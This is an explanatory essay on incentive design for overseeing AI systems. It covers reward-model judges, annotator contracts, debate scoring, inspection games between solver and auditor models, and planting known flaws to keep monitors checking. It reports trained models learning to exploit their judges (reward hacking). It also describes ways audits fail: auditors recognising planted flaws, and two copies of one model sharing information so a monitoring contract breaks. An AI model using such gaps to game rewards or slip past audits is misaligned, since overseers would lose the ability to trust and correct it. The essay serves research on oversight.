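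*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that human annotators favour answers that match the user's beliefs, and that training a model for human approval can raise approval while barely changing correctness. It also cites an estimate that simply preferring longer answers reproduces about 57% of human choices in two large datasets. A reward model can learn this preference without checking anything. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) notes that developers also tend to drop or downweight items on which annotators disagree. Careful checking would probably matter most for some of these items.

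### Reward models that reason or run code

A basic reward model uses about the same amount of computation on every answer. Newer ones can write out their reasoning before giving a score, so the amount can vary.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much reasoning helps a judge. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, graded answers from 0 to 9, and smaller models learned to predict its grades. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the large model, a judge that reasoned for an average of 43 tokens scored 79.9, one that used 200 tokens scored 86.0 and one that used 982 scored 89.3, so extra tokens helped less as the reasoning got longer.

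The reward probably had little to do with this. It was 1 minus the squared error divided by 81, so a judge that was off by one grade lost only about 0.012. The best judges first learned to reason by imitating the large model's written reasoning, and the reinforcement learning that followed mostly fixed badly formatted verdicts.

Agreement on a fixed test set also poorly predicted how well a judge worked as a reward. A 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason reached 87.8, yet every model trained against judges of this kind learned to exploit them. Models trained against the best reasoning judges also earned high grades from gpt-oss-120b, but some had learned to get those grades without giving good answers. The judges had been rewarded for predicting gpt-oss-120b's grades, so in that sense they had done what they were trained to do.

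Tools can give a judge better evidence than reasoning alone. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a judge that can write and run code before it gives a verdict. A correct verdict gets a reward of 1 if the output has the right format and the code runs without errors in at most three calls, and 0.1 otherwise. A wrong verdict gets 0. For many of the training pairs, a program or a reference solution had determined which answer was better, so code that finds the truth also predicts the label.

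On prompts about safety or general helpfulness, the judge earns the full reward only if it runs no code. A judge that used code and was right every time would earn 0.1, while one that guessed at random between two answers without running code would earn 0.5 on average. The rule was meant to discourage needless tool calls, but it also discourages useful ones.

The judge outperformed strong reasoning-only judges by up to 6.4% when scoring answers one at a time and by up to 7.7% when comparing pairs. At 4 billion parameters, a version trained without examples from a stronger model did 1.2% better than a version trained with them. Compared with the grading experiment, these results are better evidence that rewards can teach a judge to check.

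Other reward models use evidence from outside the answer. *OpenReward* (2025) trains one to retrieve evidence before it judges a long answer, and reports large improvements over existing methods. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model to check search agents' answers across several sources. The model reaches 83.9% exact accuracy on the paper's benchmark. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that external validation tools helped AI annotators most on advanced programming, but gave mixed results on advanced mathematics and added cost and complexity.

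A developer can save computation by checking only the doubtful cases. The reward model in *Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) first produces several quick answers and reasons at length only if fewer than 80% of them agree. About 58% of benchmark items needed no long reasoning. However, if the model makes the same mistake in every quick answer, the answers will agree and it will skip the longer reasoning.

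### Contracts for annotators

Reward models learn whatever annotators choose, so developers need careful annotators to train reliable models. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets. But carelessness is hard to tell from disagreement when a question has no single right answer.

A company can check an annotator by comparing their choices with an expert's. Suppose 70% of careful people would prefer the first of two answers, and the expert is a typical careful person. A fully careful annotator then agrees with the expert only 58% of the time, while one who flips a coin agrees 50% of the time. On three of the four real datasets that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined, even an ideal test needed 100 to 500 items to assess one annotator reliably. If the annotator labels 1,000 items a week, that is 10% to 50% of a week's work. The company could almost have the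 experts do the labelling instead, but it would then need a way to check the experts.

They propose showing the annotator some items twice. If careful annotators repeat their choice 95% of the time, the agreement rate ranges from 50% for someone who chooses at random to 95%, and measuring it takes far fewer items. The method's weakness is that it assumes careless annotators choose at random. Someone who always picks the longer answer will repeat every choice without reading anything, just as reviewers who follow an easy cue can beat peer prediction.

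Known-answer questions, often called golden questions, avoid this problem if the easy cue gives the wrong answer to some of them. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) study a contract that pays a bonus to annotators who do well enough on such questions. They conclude that the questions should look like ordinary items and have answers that careful people agree on. They find candidates by taking the comparisons that an existing reward model rates as most certain, and suggest that human experts then filter the list. On most of the six datasets they tested, the reward model matched the human choice in over 90% of the tenth of comparisons it rated most certain.

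They compared these golden questions with obvious attention checks, such as an instruction to select the first option, in an experiment with 90 paid annotators. For both types, annotators who answered every question correctly were more accurate on the ordinary items than those who missed at least one. The gap was wider for the golden questions, so they identified careful annotators better. The experiment doesn't show that the bonus made anyone more careful. The selection method also favours easy questions, which someone may get right at a glance.

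Liu, Cai and colleagues say that a few dozen golden questions, or up to a hundred, should be enough, while too few would let annotators game the system. But adding more questions to a pass-or-fail test helps less than one might expect, because a longer test measures error rates more accurately and annotators can then safely aim closer to the pass mark. Suppose annotators get the bonus if they make mistakes on at most 10% of the golden questions. With 50 questions, an annotator with a true error rate of 5% passes about 96% of the time. With 500 questions, an annotator with an error rate of 8% has nearly the same chance.

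For this reason, the company's shortfall from the ideal of observing quality directly shrinks slowly under a bonus, in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for n checks. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n if pay instead rises steadily with measured quality, and that no contract achieves a faster rate. Quadrupling the number of checks therefore cuts the shortfall to a quarter if pay rises steadily, but only to slightly less than half with a bonus.

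### Charging judges for longer debates

Some overseers have to decide how long to keep looking. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people judge debates about short stories that only the debaters had read. After each round, the judge stated a probability for each of two answers and chose whether to continue. The judge's final score was

log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × (number of extra rounds).

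The first term rewards honesty, and the second makes another round worthwhile only if the judge expects to learn enough from it. Suppose a judge is 90% sure. If the next round seems equally likely to move that to 98% or 82%, the judge gains 0.058 points on average, which is more than the charge. If it would only move the judge to 95% or 85%, the average gain is 0.021 points, which is less than the charge. The charge did not apply to the debaters, because it might have led a debater who expected to lose to make a worse argument to end the debate sooner.

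Judges reached the right answer in 84% of debates, compared with 74% when they questioned a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The debates were also about a third shorter. Still, in 33% of the debates they judged wrongly, judges had stopped too early, either after a single round or immediately after changing their minds.

Overconfidence may explain some of this. A judge who feels 98% sure expects to gain only 0.14 points even from a round that settles the question, compared with 0.61 for a judge who is 85% sure. Michael and colleagues found that judges were fairly well calibrated overall but overconfident when they were very sure. A proper score can't fully correct this, because forecasters decide how much research to do based on their own estimates of what they might learn.

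The score also didn't affect judges' hourly wage, only their place on a leaderboard. Since all judges faced the same penalty, the experiment doesn't show how a larger or smaller one would have changed their effort.

### An auditor with less and less to find

Each judge in those debates had a new question to settle, but an auditor who watches the same AI system for a long time has less to find the better the system behaves.

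Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, describe this with an inspection game, a model that economists have long used to study law enforcement. A solver gives an answer, which may be good or bad. An auditor decides whether to send it for a thorough review that settles the matter. Suppose the auditor earns 1 for catching a bad answer, pays 0.1 for each audit, and pays another 0.2 for a false alarm if the answer turns out to be good. If a share a of the answers are good, an audit earns on average

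(1 − a) − 0.2a − 0.1 = 0.9 − 1.2a.

This is zero when a is 0.75. If more than 75% of answers were good, the auditor would stop auditing, and the solver would have no reason to give good answers. If fewer were good, the auditor would check everything, and the solver would always give good answers as long as the penalty for a bad answer exceeded the gain from it. The only equilibrium is therefore at 75%.

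The audit rate comes from the solver's side. Suppose a bad answer gains the solver 0.5, perhaps by saving effort, and getting caught costs it 1. The solver is indifferent between good and bad answers when the auditor checks half of them. In general,

share of good answers = (catch reward − audit cost) / (catch reward + false-alarm cost)

audit rate = gain from a bad answer / penalty for getting caught.

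The auditor's payments therefore determine how often the solver behaves, and the solver's payments determine how often the auditor checks. The next table changes one payment at a time:

| Change | Good answers | Audit rate | Bad answers that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Double the solver's penalty | 75% | 25% | 18.8% |
| Double the reward for a catch | 86% | 50% | 6.8% |
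| Halve the cost of an audit | 79% | 50% | 10.4% |
| Drop the false-alarm cost | 90% | 50% | 5.0% |

Doubling the penalty doesn't make the solver behave better, because the auditor responds by checking half as often, so more bad answers get through. In doubly-efficient debate, by contrast, a larger prize made false records rarer because it also raised the reward for checking.

A designer who can commit to a fixed audit rate avoids this problem. In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) consider an agent that gains V if a bad proposal gets through and loses L if an audit exposes it. If honest and false reports take equal effort, the agent has no reason to lie when the chance of detection is at least V/(V + L). That is 50% when the gain and loss are equal and 10% when the loss is nine times the gain, so a heavier penalty does lower the detection rate needed here.

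A test of this idea used two copies of GPT-4.1, one as a trader and the other as a risk manager. Randomly checking a few of the trader's claims kept bad approvals about as rare as full audits did. However, bad approvals were rare at every audit rate, so requiring checkable claims may have mattered more than the audits. The audits were also simple consistency checks, so the test left out the hard part, which is motivating an auditor to investigate.

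### Changing the rewards during training

Models in training may never settle at the equilibrium of the inspection game because, as Agarwal and colleagues note, it is not stable in general. Frequent audits can make the solver behave, but the auditor then learns to stop checking and the solver misbehaves again. Agarwal and colleagues propose changing the rewards as training goes on to keep the solver behaving without constant audits.

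Their method chooses among eight sets of rewards. After each stage of training, it scores the results on separate problems and picks a set for the next stage, favouring those that have worked well but sometimes trying others. The score is 1 for a correct answer that the auditor leaves alone, 0.5 for a mistake the auditor catches, 0.1 when the solver declines to answer, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a mistake the auditor misses.

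In the experiment, a 7-billion-parameter solver wrote a Python program or declined to. An auditor of the same size could then write one test meant to expose a bug. Before training, the solver submitted a wrong program on 61.9% of attempts at the held-out problems. After training, the rates were these:

| Training method | Wrong programs submitted |
|---|---|
| Solver and auditor, adaptive rewards | 28.6% |
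| Solver and auditor, fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed right-or-wrong rewards | 60.8% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |

On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, the solver trained with adaptive rewards submitted wrong programs 56.8% of the time, compared with 84.0% under fixed right-or-wrong rewards. But it also declined far more often and solved fewer problems overall. On the designer's own measure, it did worse than the fixed-reward solver, the solver trained alone and the original model. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the balance it had learned between answering and declining didn't suit the new problems.

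Each method had only one training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The main comparison supports adjusting rewards during training, but it changed whole sets of rewards at once, so it doesn't test the prediction that a heavier penalty for the solver leads to less auditing.

### Planting known flaws

If an auditor earns 1 for catching a flaw, and loses 0.1 for each audit and 0.2 for each false alarm, auditing is worthwhile only if at least 25% of items are flawed. If 1% of a coding agent's patches are flawed, the auditor does best by approving them all without reading them.

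The designer can raise the reward for a catch, but it would have to be about 30. Another option is to plant items with known flaws. To bring the share of flawed items up to 25%, about 24% of everything the auditor sees would have to be planted, or 320 items for every 1,000 real ones. The designer can also combine the two:

| Reward for a catch | Share of flawed items needed | Planted items per 1,000 real ones |
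|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 320 |
| 2 | 13.6% | 146 |
| 5 | 5.8% | 51 |
| 10 | 2.9% | 20 |
| 30 | 1.0% | 0 |

A moderate increase in the reward greatly reduces the number of planted items. Planting items also solves the problem in the inspection game, because the auditor still has something to find even when the solver always behaves.

The economist David Rahman developed the general idea in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012). In his contract, the designer occasionally tells a worker in secret to shirk, and pays the monitor for reporting it. Because the designer knows what the worker was told to do, they can check the monitor's report without watching the worker. The planned lapses can be very rare, but the rarer they are, the more the designer has to pay for reporting one. The monitor must have no way of learning the instructions, so the contract fails if the worker and monitor share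 information. This might be hard to prevent when they are two copies of the same AI model.

An auditor may also learn to recognise planted flaws. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test for reward models, includes factual errors that models made naturally and errors they were instructed to make. Reward models were worse at spotting the natural errors. An auditor could therefore do well on planted flaws and still miss most real ones.

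Even partial recognition can remove the auditor's incentive to check. Suppose the auditor can spot half of the 320 planted items and flag them without further work. The remaining 1,160 items contain 160 planted flaws and 10 real ones, so only about 15% are flawed, and auditing them is no longer worthwhile. The designer would have to plant twice as many flaws to restore the incentive.

Real flaws that earlier audits missed should make better planted items, because they arose naturally and are known to be hard to find. But the designer may have few of them, especially if the system rarely fails.

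### When people stop checking

People who use AI at work face a similar choice between checking and approving, but they can also do the task themselves. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) cites experiments in which people relied more on AI advice for harder and less predictable tasks, even where the AI was less accurate. It also cites evidence that people check less carefully when they are short of time or have a lot to keep in mind. Both findings suggest that people check least carefully where mistakes are most likely.

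In their model, this can happen without laziness or misplaced trust. In one example, a worker gains 8 if a task succeeds and loses 6 if it fails. The worker succeeds 75% of the time, and an AI system succeeds 65% of the time at no cost to the worker. The worker can do the task, hand it to the AI system, or hand it over and check the result.

Checking is never worthwhile for a worker who is slow enough at finding the AI system's mistakes. Handing the task over lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points, so this worker loses an expected 0.1 × 14 = 1.4. The worker will therefore do the task if the effort required is worth less than 1.4, and otherwise will hand it over without checking. At that threshold, a tiny increase in the effort required drops the success rate from 75% to 65%. The worker is equally well off either way, but in this example the employer's benefit falls from about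 7.1 to 4.9.

If the employer raised the worker's loss from failure from 6 to 12, the tipping point would rise to 2.0 and checking would become more valuable. But Huang and colleagues find that changing workers' incentives or improving the AI system doesn't always benefit the employer, because either change can also move workers to a different way of working.

A better AI system also makes checking less rewarding, because in the model the value of looking for mistakes is proportional to how often the system makes them. If its success rate rises from 65% to 95%, mistakes become one seventh as common, so a worker has to be seven times as good at finding them before checking is worthwhile. Delegation is then the right choice, since the system is more reliable than the worker. But most workers may stop looking for the mistakes that remain, including any that would harm the employer far more than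 they would harm the worker.
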